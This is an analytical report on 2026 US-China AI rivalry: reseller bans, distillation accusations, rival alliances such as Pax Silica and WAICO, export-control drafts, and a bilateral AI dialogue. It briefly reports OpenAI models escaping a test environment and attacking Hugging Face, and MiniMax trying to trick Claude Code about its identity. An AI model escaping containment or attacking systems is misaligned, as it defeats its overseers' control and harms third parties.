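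The ministry's complaints, as TechRadar reports them, are mostly about resellers, although TechRadar presents the warning as part of a Chinese crackdown on Western models. Warning people about insecure resellers is different from banning Claude, but the practical difference may be small, since most people in China have no authorised way to buy it.

Alibaba went further and banned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from 10 July. Anthropic's terms already excluded Alibaba as a customer, so the ban mainly affects employees who had found another way to use it. The ban also protects Alibaba's code from resellers and a foreign competitor. American companies, by contrast, can run Alibaba's Qwen models without sharing any data with Alibaba.

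### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the most contested use of American models in China. American officials accused Moonshot of it in July. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI broadened the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

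According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies spread their requests among APIs, cloud providers and transfer stations, and switched routes when a provider blocked one. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product.

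The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but that claim is harder to establish than the copying itself. Ten billion tokens of American answers would be less than 0.07 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained R1's underlying model. Distilled answers can matter far out of proportion to their volume, because developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples in the later stages of training. But they do not replace the main training run or the chips for it, some of which Chinese companies rent abroad.

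Some of the agencies' dates conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but the dates would still be wrong.

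The claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 could be true. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and then again from 1 July, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access before it announced Kimi K3 and about a month before it published the weights. That was enough time to collect examples for the last stage of training, but Moonshot must have built most of the model without them.

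MOFCOM had already rejected the accusation in July. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's answers, although web pages it had collected contained many of them. This is a reasonable explanation for some similarities between models, but it does not explain why anyone in China would need a network of proxies that changes route when blocked.

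The American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its scale and to the companies' use of false or unauthorised access to get around the developers' terms. Garbarino and Moolenaar call the result "stolen intelligence", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions. Breaking a provider's terms is primarily a matter of contract, and whether copying a model's answers is also theft is a harder legal question.

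American companies have also taken part in this exchange. American data-labelling firms reportedly earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories, though the House chairmen treat that figure as unconfirmed. If Moonshot did train on American models, Anysphere may have brought some of those models' abilities back to the United States in Composer 2.

Large-scale distillation is very likely, since six companies used similar methods over nearly two years and there is a thriving resale market. It is much less certain how far the Chinese models would have fallen behind without it. Finding out would require comparing models trained with and without the American data, which only the Chinese developers could easily do.

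The agencies advise American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a rival's training data, but they could also harm an innocent customer whose heavy use looks suspicious. A programmer, for example, might not realise that the provider had made an answer worse on purpose.

### Flows that have grown, shrunk or gone uncounted

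Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies use on OpenRouter has risen from 11 to about 60 per cent. This is a large increase, although it does not show Chinese models' share of the whole American market.

American civilian agencies have to remove DeepSeek's products, so their use of them should be shrinking, but nobody has published a figure for how much they used before. Authorised sales of American models to Chinese-controlled companies have shrunk, mostly because American developers chose to stop them. Alibaba's ban rules out one more use.

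No reliable figures exist for three other flows. Companies that run downloaded Chinese weights don't have to report it, resellers hide where their customers are, and the American agencies give only a rough idea of the scale of distillation. Both governments' restrictions could make these flows harder to measure, because companies that fear criticism for using a foreign model have a reason not to disclose it.

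## What Washington and Beijing offer and ask of other countries

If AI is splitting into two systems, other countries are probably under pressure to join one of them. In 2026 Washington and Beijing each recruited dozens of partners, and the State Department drafted a letter to tell American partners that they could not belong to both groups. In late October one country, Kazakhstan, still belonged to both.

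| Text | Date | Led by | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | United States | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | United States | 35 |
| Founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2026 | China | 29 |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | United States | 10 |

### The Pax Silica declaration

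Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its first signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union, joined at a summit in Washington in June (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find the group unfocused and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

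The *Pax Silica Declaration*, as published by the Government of Lithuania, commits its signatories to very little. They "encourage" partnerships across the supply chain, including on frontier models, and want to reduce "excessive dependencies". They also recognise the importance of protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not name China, rule out any supplier or forbid members from joining another group. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital ministry, called it non-binding two days after the first summit.

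It does promise that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

The AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States and 34 others signed in June, is mostly about light regulation, joint research and private investment. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports "trusted AI models", both open and closed. It doesn't define "trusted", and a signatory that runs Alibaba's Qwen would go against the statement only if the word excludes Chinese developers.

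Washington also offers money, though it is unclear how much has arrived. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, cited a $50 million logistics platform for Panama and an economic security zone in the Philippines, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). The State Department had said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent or, as of mid-November, who would receive the Panama money.

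*US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people have protested against the planned Philippine hub, which would be about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### Trusted access in June

On 12 June, six months after the promise of access, the Commerce Department cut all foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to people in Japan and Britain, both founding members of Pax Silica, just as it did to people in China.

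Leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, met in Évian, France, three days later. The obvious question for America's allies was trusted access, an arrangement that would let vetted foreign users have models that Washington keeps from everyone else. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral AI to a working lunch with the leaders, where they could discuss such an arrangement.

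The summit does not seem to have settled the question of foreign access to American models, and Tanner and colleagues mention no agreement on it. They report that the leaders adopted nine declarations and that, apart from child safety, the AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

Governments kept joining Pax Silica anyway. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, when Fable 5 had been offline for almost two weeks. On the second day of the summit where the EU signed, the US Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations, but not for the governments that had just signed.

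The shutdown evidently did not deter these governments from signing, but they may still have doubted that American models were reliable. Chips and investment were good enough reasons to sign. A government that feared being cut off again also had a reason to get closer to the officials who would make that decision. But Fable 5 came back for members and non-members on the same day, 1 July.

### Xi's offer in Shanghai

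President Xi Jinping made China's counter-offer on 17 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and criticised the "overstretching" of national security, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI*. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

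The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year. If the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, shared the places equally, each would get seven or eight. That could help a ministry with hardly any specialists, but it would not do much for a country's AI industry.

The day before the speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement founding WAICO. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation a year earlier. It will be based in Shanghai, and Chinese state media say its purpose is to promote global AI governance.

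Beijing apparently did not ask Kazakhstan to choose between the American and Chinese initiatives. The country's AI minister had signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before the Shanghai meeting. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports that in Shanghai its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, sat beside Xi and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. China had an obvious interest in welcoming Kazakhstan, since a member of the American group was a more useful guest than a country with no other options.

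### The promise of open models

Xi also promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative for countries that cannot afford or easily get the leading closed systems, according to The Times of Central Asia. This was the most valuable part of the offer, and Chinese officials were discussing whether to restrict it. Reuters had reported their talks ten days before the speech, and the Financial Times reported the plan to limit foreign downloads four days after it.

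Such limits would have removed most of the difference between the Chinese offer and an American one. A health ministry that could use a Chinese model only online would again be a foreign company's customer, though probably at a lower price.

So far the promise has held. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 ten days after the speech. October's draft export list still allows open release, although the ministry could later refuse licences for it. The promise never covered models that Chinese companies choose to keep closed. Joining WAICO gives a country no better access to published weights, since anyone can already download them.

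Poorer countries also need chips to run the models on. Kimi K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, so a user needs at least 20 H200s just to load the model. At a rough price of $30,000 a chip, that is $600,000 before servers, electricity or staff. Compressed versions need fewer chips, and the smaller Qwen models fit on one, so the offer is still useful to a country with a modest budget. But a government that wants the best open Chinese model will probably have to run it on American chips, which may need an American licence.

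### The draft letter of August

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Countries that also signed up for Beijing's framework would be excluded from the American coalition. A US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The draft, in the Reuters text carried by The Jerusalem Post, calls signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" that is incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It doesn't name China.

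The draft goes beyond what its recipients had agreed to, since neither the declaration nor the June statement requires members to stay out of other groups. The declaration had only 25 signatories, so the letter would have held at least ten of the 35 to a commitment they never made. Its tone is also very different from Helberg's seven weeks earlier, when he said that Pax Silica "remains very flexible" and was a "two-way street".

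But it is narrower than some coverage suggested. The passages Reuters quoted are about joining organisations and contain no demand to stop using Chinese technology. A government could satisfy the letter by staying out of WAICO and still run its public services on Qwen. Reuters does describe reducing reliance on adversaries' AI models as a long-term aim of Pax Silica, so Washington may ask for that later.

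No public evidence shows that the State Department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether the text might change. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The few governments that responded publicly were therefore reacting to a news report.

The clearest reactions came from Central Asia, where Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were both resisting US pressure, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (26 August 2026). Uzbekistan has signed up to WAICO and is not in Pax Silica, but it wants to cooperate more with the United States. Under the draft, it would have had to make concessions before getting that cooperation.

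The Times of Central Asia reported in September that Kazakhstan was still in Pax Silica, and RUSI still counted it in both groups on 22 October. The department may have dropped the letter, or sent it and not enforced it. Expelling Kazakhstan would be awkward because Washington wants its critical minerals so that it can depend less on China's.

In August people were sharing maps of a "new Cold War" that coloured Pax Silica countries blue and WAICO countries red, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica or WAICO* (2026). Such maps make the division look more complete than it is, because about 140 of the UN's 193 members had signed neither text. But among the signatories, 25 on one side and 29 on the other, only Kazakhstan had signed both.

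### The San Francisco Declaration

Washington asked for somewhat more on November 15, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Israel, India, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. Their broad definition of the technologies they want to protect includes software and know-how as well as the parts and materials needed to make AI products. One of their five planned working groups will deal with technology security.

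The declaration could become the basis for joint restrictions on China, but it isn't yet. Ifeng's *US and Nine Countries Sign Declaration on AI Supply-Chain Security* (2026) points out that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies or binding system of shared export controls. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation that depends on later decisions by each government.

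The Financial Times, as summarised by Ifeng, reported that some EU members worried the American rules were too broad and would limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy. It still expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week. The Netherlands matters most for chips because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

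Kazakhstan was not among the ten, but this is weak evidence that it was penalized for joining WAICO. The signing took place at a retreat for the initiative's founders, and most other members were also absent.

China's foreign ministry replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, similarly called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". That description fits the State Department's August draft better than the November text. China's own draft export list had come out only a month before.

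Joining the circle did not guarantee easier access to American technology. The day after Singapore signed, BIS announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going there.

### What importers did after losing Fable 5

American critics of the June shutdown expected it to drive customers to China. Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing on the summits, wrote in the title of a 1 July article that the embargo "scorches" the administration's "hopes to export American AI". In August a Senate letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) warned that companies and governments might hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models if Washington could cut off American ones without explanation.

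The letter's evidence for this is suggestive at best. It says that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the US Entity List, presumably Zhipu, roughly doubled after the suspension. Investors expected the laboratory to gain, but a higher share price doesn't show that any customer switched, and Zhipu had other good news that summer, including a strong new model.

In the letter's other example, a company investigating a break-in turned to a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests. The obstacle was safeguards rather than nationality. If American developers respond to government pressure by making their models refuse more, as the senators fear, they could lose foreign customers even if access is never interrupted.

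The shutdown strengthened the case in Europe for building frontier models there. The European Commission had announced €20 billion for large AI computing centres in February 2025, partly so that European companies could train their own frontier models. Supporters of that plan had often had to rely on warnings about what Washington might do one day, but after June they could point to 18 days when European customers had no access to a model they were paying for.

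Europe lacks the computing power to replace American models quickly. A UN scientific panel, cited by Tanner and colleagues, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. A European model would also mostly run on American chips. Washington can't switch off chips already in a French data centre, so the model would protect its users from another order like the one of 12 June. But Europe would still depend on American export policy for the next generation of chips.

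A country can also protect itself by using suppliers from both sides, as Kazakhstan does. According to RUSI, both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and Google has agreed to run part of its cloud network in Astana. The country's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on Meta's published weights. China supplies parts of several other layers of Kazakhstan's AI technology.

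Singapore also builds on both American and Chinese models, though it is a founding member of Pax Silica and has not joined WAICO. Its national AI programme has released versions of Sea-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages, based on Google's Gemma and on Alibaba's Qwen.

KazLLM would have kept working through the June shutdown because Kazakhstan has the weights, which came from an American company. A government that wants protection from Washington therefore needs a model it can download, though not necessarily a Chinese one. The best downloadable models are currently Chinese.

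Kazakhstan is much more vulnerable to American pressure over chips. It had to delay its first supercomputer while it waited for an American export licence. It now plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's newest, and hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027. Washington could press Kazakhstan to leave WAICO by holding up the licences for those chips. That would be a far stronger threat than expulsion from Pax Silica, but Nvidia would lose a large order and the Kazakh government would have a reason to ask Huawei for a quote.

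## How far the two sets of restrictions match

Semafor wrote in July that Beijing's plan echoed Washington's. The table compares the main measures as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | US Remote Access Security Act | US data-centre rule (November) | China's draft export list (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government withholds | Two models, in any form | Remote use of controlled items, above all AI chips | Advanced chips for large rentals | Unpublished technology for top models, agents and AI chips |
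| From whom | All foreign persons | Any foreigner (House text) or users from four countries (Senate text) | Foreign data centres serving companies from arms-embargoed countries, and most buyers in five other countries | All foreign recipients |
| Trigger | A letter naming the models | A finding of serious risk, then BIS regulations | Over 12 million TPP for such companies, or delivery to one of the five countries | For large models: 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters, a global top-ten rank or sensitive training data |
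| Does API use stay open? | No | Yes under the Senate text, but BIS could restrict it under the House text | Yes, though heavy use is a grey area | Yes, at least for restricted models |
| Legal status | Withdrawn on 30 June | Passed by the House, pending in the Senate | In force since 19 November | Draft, with a duty to register exports since 16 October |
| Stated reason | Risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models | Closing a gap in the chip controls | Stopping Chinese companies from renting what they cannot buy | Routine update and national security |

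### What a foreign customer would lose

Suppose a software company in São Paulo uses AI from both countries. In June it lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Since November, a Brazilian data centre serving the company has needed an American licence to buy advanced chips, even if all its customers are Brazilian. Under China's draft, the company could still use Chinese models through an API and download published weights. The new list would affect it only if it wanted to run a closed model on its own servers or buy a Chinese developer.

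For most foreign users, the Chinese draft is much milder than the American order was, although this compares a draft with an order that no longer exists. On 5 December neither government was stopping ordinary foreigners from using its country's public models online, but both could make access harder at short notice. Lutnick can send Anthropic another letter, and MOFCOM, once its list is final, can stop automatically granting licences for open releases.

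This is the best argument that the two sides match, and it is a good one, but their powers differ. Commerce showed that it can act within hours to shut down a service people are already using, relying on a legal theory that no court has tested. MOFCOM's power over a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them, and developers would know the thresholds in advance. A foreign customer might reasonably find the Chinese system more predictable, although the NDRC undid the Manus deal in one sentence, without explaining why.

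The two governments also seem to have swapped positions on controlling model weights. China proposed its control in October, and a month later BIS deleted the only American one. Washington can limit who trains a frontier model by limiting who gets the chips. Beijing cannot do this because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, so the Chinese government is trying to hold on to the country's models and the companies that build them.

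The swap matters less than it appears to, because both controls mainly concern closed models, whose developers have their own reasons to keep the weights secret.

The draft does not restrict foreigners from renting Chinese computing power, and hardly any large Chinese-owned data centres exist abroad. Its nearest equivalents are the entries on designing AI chips and linking them into clusters, which cover the knowledge needed to build a large data centre, whereas Washington is restricting the use of one. Both systems can apply when a Chinese company works abroad. If Alibaba wanted to run an unpublished frontier model on Nvidia chips at its own data centre in Malaysia, it could need an American licence for the chips and a Chinese licence, which would be automatic, to move the weights there.

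### Where both governments restrict the same thing

The two sets of restrictions match most closely on investment, since Washington and Beijing now both restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. American investors took part in 17 per cent of investment deals in these companies between 2015 and 2021, according to figures cited in *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a 2024 report by the German think tank MERICS. The effect on China's AI industry may be modest because MERICS found that the industry relied mainly on domestic capital, but American investors also brought management experience and contacts.

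Both governments also limit China's purchases of the H200 chip. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in making American policy look generous, but Beijing had been discouraging purchases of American chips since before the H200 went on sale in China.

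### Did China copy the United States?

Hsiao argued that Chinese limits would mirror American ones. Hsiao also saw the Chinese limits as a sign that both countries increasingly regard their best models as strategic assets. Only the first claim implies that one government followed the other.

Imitation, retaliation and a shared response to more capable models would each leave different evidence. If one government were imitating the other, it would copy the other's methods. If China were retaliating, it would target American companies and probably offer to stop if Washington did. If both governments were alarmed by the same models, they would act at about the same time, each using its existing laws.

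#### The order of events

The United States was the first to consider controlling access to models. MERICS mentions reports that the Commerce Department was studying how to keep certain foreigners from using the most powerful models. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, and the order on Fable 5 in June 2026. Reuters reported on the Chinese talks less than four weeks after that order, and the draft list came out in October.

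The sequence is weaker evidence that China was responding to Lutnick's letter once the Chinese dates are included. On 7 July Reuters described a month of meetings, so they began around the time of the letter and possibly before it. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to CCTV, says that work on the draft list started in the first half of 2026. If that is right, officials had probably begun drafting before they knew that Commerce would use export law against a model, because Anthropic received the letter only 18 days before the half-year ended. However, state media would prefer that version, and officials could have changed the AI entries after June.

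The consultancy Trivium China made the strongest statement that Beijing wanted what Washington had, writing on 8 July that "Beijing wants a similar function." This was its own interpretation, under the heading "What's probably going on", and Reuters had not reported it. The "function" was the US government's work with developers to control the release of models such as Mythos, at home as well as abroad, rather than the June order specifically. China's draft does not provide this function, because it gives MOFCOM no say over which Chinese users get a model.

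#### The 10^26 threshold

The most concrete evidence of copying is the figure of 10^26 training operations. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than that number. By outside estimates, GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had taken about a fifth as many, so the order was meant for the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but BIS had already used the same figure in the Diffusion Rule as a threshold for export licences.

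MOFCOM's draft uses 10^26 for export licences too. When MOFCOM published it, the American listing was still in the regulations but had not been enforced for 17 months. Another of China's tests, a place in the global top ten, also has a rough American precedent, because BIS had decided not to control closed models weaker than the best open-weight one.

Chinese officials are unlikely to have arrived at 10^26 independently. The number has no technical significance, and they could as easily have chosen 5 × 10^25. But by 2026 it was no longer just an American export threshold. California used it in its 2025 law on frontier AI, and companies and researchers worldwide used it as shorthand for a very large training run. Chinese officials could therefore have adopted the number as a familiar measure of size without copying American policy.

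MOFCOM could also have copied the European Union, whose AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Kimi K3, roughly estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the European threshold but is far below the American one. A ministry that had consulted its AI companies had good reason to prefer the higher threshold, regardless of who had used it first. The limit of 2 trillion parameters, which will matter more in practice, does not come from the American rules.

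#### The catalogue's history and the Manus case

MOFCOM has responded to the charge of copying by saying that the revision is routine. The catalogue dates from 2001, and 17 of the 40 new entries have nothing to do with AI. That explanation accounts well for the draft's form.

It is weaker evidence of motive, because an old list can be used for a new purpose, as happened with TikTok's owner in 2020. A purely routine update also would not obviously need a registration duty that starts on the day of publication.

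The Manus case is better evidence that China had its own reasons. Beijing had ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and had reportedly limited AI researchers' travel, before the US Commerce Department restricted any American model. The strongest counterargument is that these measures applied to owners and staff, so they don't show that Beijing was thinking about foreign users before June.

But the draft leaves foreign users their API access and published weights, so it isn't mainly about them either. Its treatment of a foreign takeover as an export responds to what happened with Manus, and would make little sense as a copy of what Commerce did to Anthropic.

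#### Retaliation

MOFCOM has copied American export controls before, in retaliation. In October 2025 it claimed the right to require licences for goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The United States has long made similar claims over foreign products with American content. Beijing suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce with Washington.

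The AI draft looks quite different. It applies equally to buyers from every country, MOFCOM asked for comments before adopting it, and anyone abroad can pass on published weights without asking Beijing. It appeared three weeks after a friendly summit in Washington. The draft also lets American companies get the next open-weight models, when blocking that access would be the obvious way for MOFCOM to hurt them.

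Comments on MOFCOM's draft list closed on 15 November, the day before BIS released its data-centre rule, so MOFCOM can take the rule into account when it writes the final list. It has already threatened countermeasures. If the final list drops automatic licences for open release, or singles out American buyers, retaliation will be a much better explanation than it is now.

#### A shared response to Mythos

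Both governments began to worry about the same thing in April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. By the end of June both had taken steps towards testing models. The draft's entries on malware and on finding software flaws fit this explanation well.

The rest of the draft fits less well with the idea that the government mainly fears dangerous models. Such a government would test what models can do, as Huang Li proposed, but MOFCOM would classify most large models by their size, rank or training data. It would also let developers publish the weights of a very capable model, which is about the riskiest thing they could do with a model that is good at hacking.

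On this evidence, China probably took the computing threshold from the United States, and Mythos may well have made officials hurry. But the legal instrument is China's own, and so is the draft's main concern, keeping valuable technology and companies out of foreign hands.

### Two blocs or an uneven split

Commentators who see two blocs forming draw most of their evidence from hardware. Cytera, who has worked in the chip industry since the 1980s, says the international community of engineers has broken up into rival national industries. His example is this year's ISSCC, the leading conference on chip design, whose public programme listed no plenary speaker from a major Chinese chip or AI company. One conference programme in San Francisco is weak evidence, and Cytera notes that SEMICON China, a trade show, still attracts speakers from the American chipmaker AMD and from Siemens. He expects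 such shows to stay international for longer than conferences on the most advanced work.

The reaction to the November rule is stronger evidence. Nvidia has halted shipments of AI servers to several Southeast Asian countries while it screens orders, and Taiwanese manufacturers have paused deliveries, according to Faisal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship models. If those models turn out well, Chinese developers will have less reason to return to Nvidia even if Washington relaxes its controls.

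But Chinese companies have an incentive to sound independent when they speak to investors, and one training run on domestic chips doesn't mean a company has stopped renting American ones.

García-Herrero argues that it is more useful to ask where AI could split in two than whether it will. The internet and the telephone system acquired national barriers such as China's Great Firewall, but the underlying networks stayed connected because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it. AI has no such general incentive to stay unified, so whether a layer splits depends on whether someone can control it. Governments can restrict access to hardware because a few countries control advanced chips, the machines that make them and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. They can't do the same with models, because people everywhere already run open weights, and because officials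 would struggle to enforce sanctions on distillation, which leaves almost no trace.

Her argument explains the events of 2026 better than the idea of two sealed blocs does. The flow of open models has reversed in two years. MERICS described Chinese developers building on the architecture of Meta's LLaMA models and worrying that Washington might cut off their access to American open-source software. In 2026 the American company Anysphere built Cursor's main model on one from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and people in Washington were the ones worrying.

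There are two good objections to García-Herrero's argument. One is that hardware is harder to restrict than she suggests, since Chinese companies seem to rent many American chips abroad or get them through smugglers. She could answer that the restrictions still mostly work, because smuggled and rented chips cost more and access to them can end without warning.

The more serious objection is that restrictions on software are easy to get around only while developers keep publishing their models. Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3, but foreigners don't have its successor yet, and either Moonshot or MOFCOM could keep it closed. Published models also become outdated quickly. If the leading Chinese companies followed Alibaba in selling their best models only through an API, the restrictions on software would be much harder to get around within a year or two.

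Distillation would then be the main leak, and it is easier to detect than García-Herrero suggests. American agencies named six companies and described their methods, but only after nearly two years of copying, so detection did little to hinder it.

### The Chinese complaint of an "iron curtain"

Chinese officials say that only the United States is dividing AI. Ambassador Xie Feng told Newsweek at the end of September that the two countries should race to catch up with each other rather than wrestle. He called "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation" the real source of risk, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*. His best example was a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to stop them.

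The incident shows that open models can help defenders, particularly when closed ones refuse to, but it doesn't establish Xie's broader claim that openness creates no insecurity. The hackers who attacked South Korean banks that autumn reportedly relied on an open model too.

Xie's timing was also awkward, because 16 days after his interview appeared, MOFCOM published its draft, which proposes to prohibit or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. He had not mentioned that Beijing was planning such restrictions. The draft does keep open release, which was the kind of openness he was praising.

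Faisal reports that on 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained about the iron curtain and about increasingly restrictive measures "on other countries". The second complaint has some basis. The American rule from November restricts which customers a Malaysian company may serve with chips it already owns. China's draft regulates transfers out of Chinese control, but not what a Malaysian company does with a Chinese model it has downloaded. American chip controls have also been in force since 2022, while most of China's AI entries are still proposals.

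The complaint is weaker on chips, because Beijing has itself chosen part of the hardware split by slowing imports of the H200. In 2025 it also claimed sweeping authority over other countries' goods under its rare-earth rule, which it later suspended.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments began talking to each other about AI while they were drafting these restrictions. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, MOFCOM announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led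 it, according to CCTV News.

Trump and Xi then met at the White House. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

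The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also differ by one word on the date of the next round. It is to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November, as in the American version.

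It is unclear whether that round took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

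Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks. Neither that account nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a round of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

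Bessent did report one agreement, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This would be considerably broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua reported only a general statement by Xi that AI should always remain under human control, so Beijing has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account.

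In mid-November, the incident channel was also more a plan than a working system. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The talks are weak evidence against a curtain, because governments on opposite sides of one have often talked. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, two years after East Germany built the Berlin Wall, and the hotline did nothing to reopen trade in technology. Similarly, the American and Chinese governments could alert each other to a runaway model without letting each other buy chips or download files.

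Exchanging methods for testing models would be more significant, because each side would have to reveal something about how its own systems fail. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with technical information that isn't sensitive, though distrust could hinder even that. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

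So far the talks have not slowed the restrictions. MOFCOM published its draft three weeks after the September summit, and BIS released its rule three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Both governments evidently thought the relationship could withstand these steps, and the leaders' warmth in Shenzhen suggests they were right. A consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) expected the leaders to start with farm trade because it is much easier to agree on than AI or chip controls.

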